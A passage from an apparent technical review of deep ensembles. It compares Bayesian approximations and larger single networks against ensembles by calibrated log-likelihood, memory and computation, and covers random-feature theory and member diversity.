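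The benefit was smaller on CIFAR, where the images leave little room for cropping. Using ten random versions of each image lowered a single VGG's calibrated NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.223 to 0.174. That is still close to the 0.171 from ten SWAG samples, which are worth 2.9 ensemble members. Random versions made the ten-member deep ensemble slightly worse, raising its calibrated NLL from 0.148 to 0.152.

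### Why samples from one mode soon stop helping

The Brier law explains how a method can average 100 predictions and be worth only two members. For independent networks, the variance of the average is V/M. Samples around one trained network are not independent, because they all depend on the seed that led to that mode. If two such samples have a correlation of ρ over training seeds, the variance of the average of k samples is

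V · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Setting this equal to V/M gives the number of independent members that the k samples are worth:

M = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. More samples remove the variation within the mode but leave the variation between modes untouched.

| Correlation ρ | 5 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
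| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The measured scores follow a similar pattern. For VGG on CIFAR-10, SWAG was worth 2.2 ensemble members with five samples, 2.9 with ten, 4.4 with 50 and 4.6 with 100. Variational inference was worth 1.8, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 members with the same numbers of samples.

The formula is only a guide, because it describes the Brier score and assumes that each sampled network is as good as a trained one, when sampled networks are often worse. A single draw from SWAG misclassified 7.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6.0% for a normally trained VGG, so the first few samples mostly offset the error that sampling had added.

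The same limit appears in Wilson and Izmailov's regression problem. Adding networks to the deep ensemble quickly brought its prediction closer to the near-exact Bayesian answer, while adding samples to the variational approximation hardly changed its distance from that answer. Wilson and Izmailov also cite Fort and colleagues (2019), who compared the diversity of predictions within one training run with the diversity across independent runs.

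Staying in one mode cannot be the only limitation, because SWAG and fast geometric ensembling also stay close to one solution, yet they are worth several times as many ensemble members as Laplace in some settings. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that weights collected during training match the shape of the mode better than the simpler distributions do. If so, a better approximation around one network could match SWAG's scores, though probably not a large ensemble's.

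### Training, storage and forward passes

A DEE doesn't measure the resources a method uses. Snapshot methods, for example, can reduce training but need many more forward passes. The next table uses the published training schedules to compare how many epochs (passes through the training data) each method needs with how many a deep ensemble of equal quality needs.

| Method and network | Samples | Epochs | DEE | Epochs for an equally good deep ensemble |
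|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast geometric ensembling, ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 200 | 3.0 | 900 |
| Fast geometric ensembling, ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 560 | 4.7 | 1,410 |
| Cyclical sampling, ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,700 | 12.2 | 3,660 |
| Snapshot ensembles, ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,000 | 6.2 | 1,860 |
| Snapshot ensembles, VGG, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4,000 | 33.8 | 13,520 |

Ten samples from fast geometric ensembling save more than three quarters of the training, but each prediction takes ten forward passes instead of three. Snapshot ensembles save about 70% of the training on VGG but waste more than half of it on ResNet-110. Ashukha and colleagues find that on CIFAR, snapshot-based methods need on average two to five times fewer epochs than an equally good deep ensemble, but inference can take up to 25 times as much computation. They also find that a poorly chosen schedule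 can remove the training advantage.

SWAG is called a single-model method, but it takes much more storage than a single network. Ashukha and colleagues kept 20 deviations, so each network required 22 vectors the size of the weights. For VGG on CIFAR-10, SWAG with 100 forward passes was equivalent to an ensemble of 4.6 members. Five ordinary networks would have needed a twentieth of the passes and less than a quarter of the storage.

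*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* describes a version of SWAG that needs more memory and compute, with up to 100 stored deviations and 200 forward passes per prediction. It also needed a separate learning rate search for each network, which tried 21 rates. On the smaller image networks, each trial took another 100 epochs, while the original training had taken at most 100. Tuning SWAG for one of these networks therefore took about as much training as 21 more ensemble members. In practice, one could choose the rate once and reuse it, which would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

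A last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less computation at inference. It places a Gaussian over only the final layer's weights, so the input passes through the rest of the network once and only the final layer runs with each of the 200 sampled settings. The storage it needs grows with the number of classes. A final layer with 256 inputs and 10 classes has 2,570 weights, including biases, and the full covariance matrix has 6.6 million entries. With 1,000 classes, the layer has 257,000 weights and the matrix has 66 billion entries, so a simpler approximation is necessary.

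### A Laplace approximation that beat large ensembles

The strongest evidence against the low scores for Laplace comes from images that differ from the training data. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, argue that the usual approximations fail because they ignore most correlations between weights. They therefore keep all the correlations, but only for a small part of the network:

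1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Estimate how uncertain each weight is and select the most uncertain ones. For a ResNet-18 they chose 42,438 of 11.2 million weights.
3. Fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the selected weights and leave the others fixed.
4. Treat the network as a linear function of the selected weights, which gives each logit z a variance s² without any sampling.
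5. Predict with p = softmax(z / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The last step resembles temperature scaling, except that the temperature depends on the input. If every logit has a variance of 8, the temperature is about 2. An unfamiliar image tends to produce a larger variance and so a less confident prediction.

Daxberger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits, then tested on corrupted photographs and rotated digits. The table compares their method with a five-member deep ensemble. All figures are averages over three seeds.

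| Test images | Error, subnetwork | Error, ensemble | NLL, subnetwork | NLL, ensemble | Brier, subnetwork | Brier, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 9% | 6% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption level 1 | 17% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption level 3 | 32% | 28% | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption level 5 | 41% | 37% | 1.47 | 1.88 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
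| MNIST, rotated 30° | 11% | 8% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, rotated 60° | 63% | 61% | 2.10 | 3.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, rotated 90° | 84% | 84% | 3.35 | 6.39 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

The ensemble had the better NLL on clean and slightly altered images, but the subnetwork overtook it at corruption level 2 and at a rotation of 45°. Daxberger and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 55 networks and found that log-likelihood levelled off at about 15 members. Under strong rotation or corruption, the subnetwork still did better than that plateau, so no ensemble size matches it there and its DEE has no finite value.

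This result is possible because averaging overconfident networks, however many, can still give predictions that are too confident on corrupted images, while the subnetwork method changes the confidence directly. The subnetwork method corrects almost no wrong answers, and the ensemble remained more accurate on the corrupted photographs and had the better Brier score at every level of corruption. The subnetwork method's lead in NLL thus comes mainly from less severe overconfidence.

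The comparison on rotated digits becomes less meaningful as the angle grows. Giving all ten digits a probability of 0.1 yields an NLL of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90, which are better than either method's scores at 90°. A deep ensemble with a higher temperature would also have scored better there, but a user with only upright digits for tuning would not know to raise the temperature.

The covariance matrix takes up 7.2 GB, enough to store about 163 copies of the ResNet-18. Daxberger and colleagues consider the matrix a better use of that memory, because the ensemble stops improving long before it reaches that size. Much smaller subnetworks also remained competitive with deep ensembles. With 1,000 selected weights, the matrix takes up 4 MB, less than a tenth of the space of one extra member. However, each prediction requires one forward pass plus one backward pass for each class. The method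 therefore needs ten backward passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, which makes it impractical for problems with many classes.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and newer variational training

Approximate posteriors may score low because the approximations are poor, rather than because the true posterior predicts badly. Testing this requires samples from close to the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran the largest such experiment in 2021, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image classifiers. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, some of their chains needed more than 60 million epochs to converge on CIFAR-10, which is enough computation to train 200,000 ensemble members at 300 epochs each. The method can therefore serve as a research reference, but it takes too much computation to replace a five-network ensemble. Later work also questioned whether the chains had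 explored the whole posterior.

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a more practical attempt. It learns a variance for each weight during training, at roughly the cost of ordinary training. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* includes it in a comparison on images, on film reviews labelled as positive or negative (SST-2) and on the molecules of QM9. The comparison reports ordinary log-likelihoods, without temperature scaling. Interpolating between the scores of one and two plain networks gives these equivalents:

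| Method, built on one network | Small WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Large WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Small WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Film reviews | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1.9 | between 2 and 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Dropout sampling | 1.9 | between 2 and 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| IVON | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

IVON did about as well as SWAG on the small image networks while using far less storage. On the other three tasks it did worse than a single ordinary network, and on the molecules its training failed to reach a useful solution. The experimenters expect more extensive tuning to improve these results, so the scores of 1.0 are weak evidence against the method.

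All of these equivalents are probably too high. The experimenters chose SWAG's learning rate and the width of the Laplace Gaussian to maximise the log-likelihood on held-out data, which also corrects overconfidence. They did not correct the plain network in this way, and temperature scaling alone was worth more than two extra members for the VGG on CIFAR-100. Even so, most of the methods were worth fewer than two networks.

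### A distribution around every member

An ensemble can cover several modes, while SWAG describes the surroundings of one. Wilson and Izmailov combined them in MultiSWAG, drawing 20 samples from each of several independent SWAG distributions. They tested it with a small ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a clearly better NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs, even when that number was large. On mildly corrupted images, it helped most when there were few runs.

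The comparison fixes the number of training runs but not the number of forward passes. With five runs, MultiSWAG averages 100 predictions and the deep ensemble averages five. Wilson and Izmailov therefore also tested MultiSWA, which uses only the mean of each SWAG distribution and needs no more forward passes than a deep ensemble. MultiSWA also did better than the deep ensemble when there were few runs, so part of the benefit comes from better individual networks rather than from sampling around them.

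*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* examines the same idea on clean test data and with larger ensembles. For each of five combinations of network and dataset, the experimenters trained 30 networks from different seeds. They added a local distribution to each, then formed 30 random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. Each ensemble with local distributions averaged 200 samples in total. The table gives the average rank by log-likelihood among five kinds of ensemble, where 1 is best.

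| Kind of ensemble | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weight averages (the means of SWAG) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with a more flexible shape | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

As the ensemble grew, plain networks rose from last place to first and SWAG fell from first to third. On CIFAR-100, SWAG lowered the NLL of a single network from 1.022 to 0.960 and the NLL of a two-member ensemble from 0.885 to 0.863. With five members it made almost no difference (0.802 with SWAG, 0.799 without), and with twenty it raised the NLL from 0.755 to 0.772.

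The differences at M = 20 are small. Any two ensembles of 20 chosen from the same 30 networks also share at least ten members, so the variation between them understates how much the results would change with a new set of networks. Still, the reversal is consistent across most of the tasks. Repeating the experiment with batch normalisation, for the Laplace versions only, gave the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the local distribution helped a single network but harmed ensembles of five or more.

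The log-likelihood had stopped improving by 200 samples, and learned weights for the members were almost exactly equal, so sampling too few networks is not the explanation. In nearly every case on CIFAR, making the local distributions narrower than the width that suited a single network improved the ensemble. For SWAG on CIFAR-10 with five or ten members, an intermediate width beat both the plain ensemble and the full-width version.

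This suggests a problem with confidence. A local distribution makes an overconfident network less confident, as does averaging independent members, and the two together make the predictions underconfident. On CIFAR-100, SWAG reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.6 to 2.0 percentage points for one network, but increased it from 4.9 to 7.9 points for an ensemble of twenty. Accuracy was similar for all five kinds of ensemble, so tuning a temperature on each complete ensemble would probably remove much of the difference in log-likelihood, though the study did not test this.

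Lower confidence can help on data unlike the training set, where a network makes more mistakes. This may be why MultiSWAG did so well on heavily corrupted images, and the two studies do not contradict each other. However, ensembles with local distributions had only a very small lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs at ten and twenty members, and the best method differed between tasks. On the molecules, SWAG detected unfamiliar inputs better than plain networks, and the simple weight averages did better still.

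For someone who can train and store ten or more networks, a plain ensemble is therefore simpler and usually better on familiar data. For someone who has room for only one or two, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* suggests considering a last-layer approximation, which adds little memory when there are few classes. SWAG improves an ensemble of one or two networks more, but its stored deviations would usually take more space than several extra members.

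Dropout is an exception. On the film review and molecule datasets, ensembles of networks trained and sampled with dropout beat plain ensembles even at M = 20. The experimenters attribute this to better regularisation during training, not to the sampling. If so, dropout improves the individual members, which lowers the asymptote rather than making the ensemble approach the old one faster.

### What the asymptote means if ensembles are Bayesian

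The dispute over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian affects what one expects from a very large ensemble. As independently trained members are added, the ensemble's prediction converges to the average over random seeds. This average need not equal the integral over weight settings that Wilson and Izmailov hold an ensemble approximates, so the log-likelihood can level off without the approximation being accurate. The average and the integral were close in the regression problem with 50 networks. For large image classifiers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation that the comparison is very hard to carry out.

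*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proposes a different connection, in which an ensemble of any size is an exact Bayesian average. The argument uses empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior using the training data. The best prior is the one that makes those data most probable, averaged over parameter settings. An average cannot exceed the largest value it includes, so the best prior puts all its weight on the settings that fit the data best. These settings all fit equally well, so the data do not change their relative weights, and the posterior is identical to the prior. Averaging over such settings with equal weights is then exact.

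Suppose the weights can take only three settings, under which the training data have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A prior that treats all three equally gives the data an average probability of 0.167. A prior split equally between the first two raises this average to 0.2, and the posterior is split equally too, which corresponds to an ensemble of two. A prior that puts all its probability on the first setting also gives 0.2, but corresponds to a single network.

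The theory thus justifies an ensemble of any size equally well, whether it has one member or twenty. In this reading, adding a sixth member changes the prior, and therefore the Bayesian answer, rather than bringing the ensemble closer to a fixed answer. The benefit of averaging must have another source, such as the reduction in variance between seeds. The argument also assumes that every member fits the training data as well as possible, which weight decay and early stopping are meant to prevent.

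Under either reading, predictions can still improve past the asymptote. Random crops improved the ImageNet ensemble of 50 from 0.788 to 0.739 without another training run, and the subnetwork method passed the plateau on corrupted images with a single network. Once an ensemble has levelled off, changing its members or how they make predictions may therefore help more than approximating the posterior more closely.

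## One larger network or several smaller ones at equal memory or computation

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one of its members, so a better score does not show that averaging is the best use of those weights. The same memory could hold one wider network. A fair comparison keeps total memory or computation fixed and varies the size and number of members.

### Three budgets that can disagree

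The budget can be the number of stored parameters, the number of arithmetic operations per prediction (usually counted as floating-point operations, or FLOPs) or the computation for training. If networks differ only in width, all three grow roughly in proportion. The number of weights and the number of operations in a convolutional network both grow roughly with the square of its width, so four half-width networks have about as many weights as one full-width network, use about as many operations per prediction, and take about as much computation to train for the same number of epochs.

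Networks that use equal memory can need different amounts of computation, for example when they process images at different resolutions. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a higher resolution adds operations without adding weights. The EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers numbered B0 to B7, grow in width, depth and resolution at once. Two small EfficientNets that together use as many operations as a larger one may therefore need more or less memory than it does.

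Hardware may process one wide layer faster than several narrow ones, even when the total number of operations is the same. The appendix to *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* reports that dividing the parameters among a fairly small number of networks made training and testing only moderately slower than with one wide network.

### What a split gains and loses

The Brier law shows what such a division has to achieve. Let A(s) be the asymptote for members with s parameters each and V(s) the variance between their seeds. One network that uses the whole budget of Ms parameters has an expected Brier score of A(Ms) + V(Ms), while M networks of size s have an expected score of A(s) + V(s)/M. Several networks are therefore better if

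A(s) − A(Ms) < V(Ms) − V(s)/M

The left side is the loss from using smaller networks, which remains even after averaging over every possible seed. The right side is the reduction in variance.

The single Inception network from 2017 has a Brier score of 0.317 and a variance of 0.046. Suppose four smaller networks replace it, each with a variance of 0.050. Averaging leaves a quarter of that variance, 0.0125, so the four networks together have a better Brier score than the single network if their asymptote is below 0.3045. Each could then score as badly as 0.354 on its own, which is clearly worse than the network they replace.

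### Memory splits on images and translation

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, measured the trade-off between one larger network and several smaller ones. They use the term "memory split" for an ensemble that divides a fixed number of parameters among several networks. They trained VGG and WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a Transformer on German-to-English translation with 160,000 training sentences. Within each architecture, they changed only the width.

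On CIFAR-100, one standard WideResNet classified 80.60% of the test images correctly. An ensemble of sixteen WideResNets, each a quarter as wide and with about 2.3 million parameters, reached 82.52%.

Splitting the budget among several networks helped at the standard size of every architecture and, in most cases, at budgets several times smaller. A single network did best at the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, the best split used more and larger networks, until the best member size levelled off. WideResNet, which makes better use of its parameters than VGG, benefited from splitting at much smaller budgets.

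A large network could do worse than an ensemble in such a comparison simply because it was poorly regularised. Chirkova and colleagues therefore ran the experiments twice, once without regularisation and once with settings tuned for each network size. Tuning mostly helped the large VGGs and WideResNets, so the best splits then had fewer and larger members, but splitting still outperformed using a single large network. The result also held for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 when they replaced the grid search with Bayesian optimisation, a more adaptive search method.

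In both searches they tuned the settings for single networks. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that slightly different settings can work better for an ensemble, so the comparison may understate how well several smaller networks can perform.

Splitting improved the calibrated NLL in the same cases where it improved accuracy. The best number of networks was usually the same for both measures or slightly higher for the NLL.

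Lobacheva and colleagues found that, for VGG on CIFAR-100, the best calibrated NLL came from more than one network at every budget they plotted, from an eighth of the standard size to four times that size. They also fitted power laws to the scores of single networks of increasing width and to the scores of the best splits at increasing budgets. The table shows values calculated from these fits, together with the fit for ensembles of standard networks.

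| Total parameters, relative to one standard VGG | One network | Standard networks | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.30 | – | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 (one) | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.99 (two) | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.91 (four) | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 0.87 (eight) | 0.87 |

The published fit parameters are rounded, so differences of about 0.02, including the one in the first row, mean little. The gap is much wider at larger budgets. Making one VGG eight times as large lowers its calibrated NLL by 0.07, while ensembling eight standard VGGs lowers it by 0.24. The fit for a single network levels off at 0.99 as width grows, a value that two standard networks already reach. That limit is an extrapolation, because the largest network trained had eight times the standard number of parameters.

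Lobacheva and colleagues predicted the best split without training every combination of width and number of networks. They extrapolated the NLL curve for each width from its six-network pilot, then compared the predictions at equal total size. In most cases this picked the best split or the one next to it on their grid. Choosing the neighbouring split raised the NLL by no more than the usual prediction error.

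### Equal operations and equal training

*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared networks by operations per prediction, using 16-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNets B0 to B5 trained on ImageNet. *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to B7 and to two other families, ResNet and MobileNetV2.

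| Ensemble | Single network | Operations, ensemble | Operations, single | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight WideResNets, width 2 | WideResNet, width 8 | 80 million | 150 million | both 95% |
| Two EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B3 | more than B3 | about 1.8 billion | similar |
| Two EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B4 | fewer than B4 | – | ensemble higher |
| Two EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 | 20.5 billion | 37 billion | equal |

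The two B5 networks use 45% fewer operations than the B7. They also take less time to train. Wang and Alon (2021) report in *Model Ensembles Are Faster Than You Think* that training on one of Google's TPU chips takes 96 days for the pair and 160 days for the B7. The eight WideResNets save memory as well as operations, because each is a quarter as wide as the large network and so has about a sixteenth of its weights.

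The result reverses for small networks. No ensemble of B0 networks came close to the accuracy of a single B1 for the same number of operations, and ensembles of MobileNetV2, a family designed for phones, needed more operations than a single MobileNetV2 of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the error of small networks is mostly bias, which averaging cannot remove, whereas the error of large networks is mostly variance. In the inequality above, A falls steeply with size when networks are small, so the left side is large.

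The crossover point is uncertain. Wang and Alon place it at about 5 billion operations for EfficientNet, but the two B3 networks that beat a B4 use only about 3.6 billion together. Kondratyuk and colleagues trained without the specialised data augmentation normally used for EfficientNets, to see the effects of overfitting more clearly. Leaving it out probably hurts larger networks more, which would make ensembles look better at smaller sizes.

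Both studies compare the networks by accuracy and average logits or log-probabilities rather than probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that averaging probabilities would not change their findings. The accuracy results probably carry over to the calibrated log-likelihood, since the two measures agreed in the memory-split experiments. The ordinary log-likelihood is harder to predict, because Wang and colleagues found that their networks were often slightly underconfident, and averaging probabilities would lower confidence further. A fair comparison would therefore need a temperature tuned separately for the single network and the ensemble.

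### A wider network with the same score as an ensemble

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues looked for other advantages of an ensemble over a single network with the same score, such as better uncertainty estimates or more resistance to unfamiliar data, and found none.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10. Both scored 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original.

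Abe and colleagues then calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as expected between two ensembles of equal quality. The ensemble and the wider network therefore improved predictions on mostly the same images. Since the Brier gain from averaging is the variance between members, the images on which members disagree are largely those that a bigger network would also predict better.

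Ensemble members disagree more on shifted data, meaning images that differ somewhat from the training set, because each member is uncertain about more of these images. People often take the extra disagreement as a sign that the ensemble detects unfamiliar images, but Abe and colleagues found almost the same amount of disagreement on familiar and shifted images when single members were equally uncertain about them. Across ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, the differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

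Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do better on shifted data than their scores on familiar data would predict. For single networks, the two scores follow a regular trend. They estimated this trend from 137 networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, then compared ensembles of four networks with it. The ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. For accuracy, the coefficients of the lines fitted to single networks and to ensembles differed by at most 1%. Combining different architectures in one ensemble did not change this.

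The large improvements that Ovadia and colleagues measured on corrupted images are consistent with this finding. They compared an ensemble with a single network of the same architecture, which also does worse on clean images. A bigger network that matched the ensemble on clean images should also match it on corrupted ones.

A later paper by two of the same researchers describes the wider network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18, which implies roughly 16 times as many weights. The ensemble of four ResNet-18s has only four times as many, so the single network needs about four times the ensemble's memory to achieve the same score. The experiment shows that one network can match an ensemble, whereas the memory-split and operation-count studies test which of the two needs fewer resources. Abe and colleagues say the choice depends on the available parameters and operations, and that training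 a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

### When infinitely many models equal one infinitely wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect ensembles and larger networks to behave alike in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature regressors, which resemble networks with one hidden layer. The D hidden units, or features, have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights.

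The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The model is overparameterized, meaning that it has more features than there are training examples (D > N). It can therefore fit every training label exactly.
- Among the output weights that fit exactly, training selects those with the smallest norm. There is no ridge penalty, which would discourage large weights.
- The features rarely take extreme values, and no training example's features are a linear combination of the others'.

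By the theorem, the average prediction of infinitely many such models, each with D features, equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features at every input. This holds for any D larger than N, so in the earlier notation A(s) is the same for every overparameterized size, and averaging infinitely many members makes up for whatever each loses by being smaller.

In the proof, Dern and colleagues write the ensemble's prediction as the infinitely wide model's prediction plus an error term, and argue that the error averages to zero. This is true for Gaussian features. For other features the listed conditions seem too weak to guarantee it, as a small example shows. Take one training example with the label 1, for which each feature equals 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one test input for which every feature equals 1. If a₁ to a_D are the feature values for the training example,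 the model's prediction for the test input is

(a₁ + … + a_D) / (a₁² + … + a_D²)

A model with infinitely many features predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.600. A model with two features predicts 1, 0.6 or 0.5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so an infinite ensemble of these models predicts 0.675. With ten features per model, the ensemble predicts 0.611. It is therefore safer to treat the predictions of an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model as approximately equal, with the approximation improving as members get wider. In one of Dern and colleagues' experiments, though, with ordinary non-Gaussian features and six training examples, the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

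Real budgets are finite, so the variance matters too. For Gaussian features, the variance of one model's prediction is proportional to

1/(D − N − 1)

Suppose there are 100 training examples and a budget of 800 features. One model with all 800 features has a variance proportional to 1/699. The average of four models with 200 features each has a variance proportional to 1/(4 × 99), or 1/396, which is 77% higher. With a budget of 8,000 features, the same calculation gives 1/7,899 and 1/7,596, a difference of 4%. The single model always has the lower variance, but the difference almost disappears once every member has far more features than there are examples.

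*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for models with a ridge penalty. It proves that when the penalty is set to its best value, dividing a fixed number of features among several models always raises the expected error, although overparameterized ensembles perform almost as well as the single model. The proof uses approximate formulas for the error of large models and treats the features as Gaussian.

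### Where trained networks depart from the theorem

Dern and colleagues tested their prediction on neural networks trained on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Ensembles of small networks with 256 units per layer had about the same error as single networks with as many parameters as the whole ensemble, which supports the theory for regression on tabular data.

For VGG on CIFAR-100, the fitted limits are 0.80 for an infinite ensemble of standard networks and 0.99 for one infinitely wide network. If the theorem applied here, the two would be equal.

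Several differences could explain the gap. A real network learns its features, and a wide network may learn different ones from a narrow network. An image classifier also has a softmax output and trains with the log loss, while the theorem covers squared error. Weight decay and dropout keep the network from fitting the training data exactly. Dern and colleagues show that a small ridge penalty changes the result only slightly, but their finding does not cover the strong regularisation of an image classifier. The wide VGGs may also have needed more careful tuning than they received. If so, part of the gap comes from the training recipe rather than from width.

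The length of training also matters. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) analyses random-feature models that pass over the same data many times. When each model has as many features as there are examples, long training makes the variance between models grow while the error they share stays bounded. A single model then has to stop early, but averaging several models reduces this variance and can make longer training worthwhile. If the data and the size of each model are fixed and the labels contain no noise, the best number of models grows at least as fast as the training time of each as computation increases.

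When data are limited, ensembles of language models have so far mostly outperformed single larger models. Yang and colleagues found that, at equal computation, four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that loss would approach 3.34 as more 300-million-parameter models are added to an ensemble, and 3.43 as a single model grows. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that ensembles outperform single models beyond some scale.

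### Larger members gain less from averaging

Lobacheva and colleagues found that wide networks benefit less from ensembling. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, as the members grew large, adding more of them reduced calibrated NLL by a smaller total amount, and the NLL that the ensemble approached with increasing size began to rise. An ensemble of ten very wide VGGs could also have a worse calibrated NLL than an ensemble of ten narrower ones. They suspect that the wide networks were regularised too little, because the effect was stronger without regularisation, but wide networks may also make more similar predictions.

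Lower disagreement among members does not necessarily make an ensemble worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built ensembles from ResNets of many widths and depths. As the members grew, disagreement first increased and then decreased, but the ensembles kept improving. Beyond a certain size, all of the improvement came from better members.

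It might seem that one could restore the lost disagreement by training the members to differ. In the same study, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles to test this, with four different ways of encouraging or discouraging disagreement. One of them uses the training loss

ensemble loss + (1 + γ) · spread

With γ = 0 this is the members' average loss, as in ordinary training. A negative γ reduces the penalty for disagreement, and a positive γ increases it. With three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, the accuracy was:

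| γ | Effect on disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | strongly encouraged | 70.16% |
| −0.5 | encouraged | 71.10% |
| 0 | ordinary training | 71.49% |
| 0.1 | discouraged | 71.37% |

Across all datasets and methods, encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% of them worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Discouraging disagreement harmed more than half of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better.

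Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions that are already correct and confident. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident. Lowering one of them to 0.79 reduces the average to 0.89 and raises the ensemble's NLL on that image from 0.01 to 0.12. A training penalty cannot target only the test images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, and large classifiers predict most images correctly and confidently. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so disagreement more often corrects an error. The explanation also implies that large regression networks should be able to benefit from forced disagreement, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues confirmed this in a further experiment.

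Using different architectures can create disagreement without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 mixed ensembles on CIFAR-10 and 427 on ImageNet, each from four networks of similar quality. When the average quality of the members was the same, mixed ensembles usually did slightly better than four networks with the same architecture. But choosing stronger members helped much more, and the best ensembles generally consisted of strong networks that disagreed very little.

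Kondratyuk and colleagues used an automated search to design a different architecture for each member. They assumed that the members run in parallel, so they limited the running time of the slowest one. After full training, the resulting ensembles of two and three networks were no more accurate than a single network with the same time limit. Training several copies of the best single architecture gave the largest improvement.

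## Reducing the memory and inference cost of an ensemble

Users who cannot use a full deep ensemble are rarely short of training time, storage and computing power all at once. A phone may have little storage, a busy web service may have little spare computing power, and a robot may have a fixed time to process each camera frame. Most methods for making ensembles more efficient reduce only one or two of these requirements.

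### Cascades

A single network already classifies many images correctly, and running the rest of the ensemble on them changes nothing. A cascade therefore runs the members one after another and stops once the prediction is confident enough. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Networks are More Efficient than One*, an early version of *Wisdom of Committees*, use the following rule:

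1. Run the first network and take its highest class probability as the confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, return the prediction.
3. Otherwise run the next network, average the logits of all networks run so far and compare the new confidence with the next threshold.
4. After the last network, return the average whatever its confidence.

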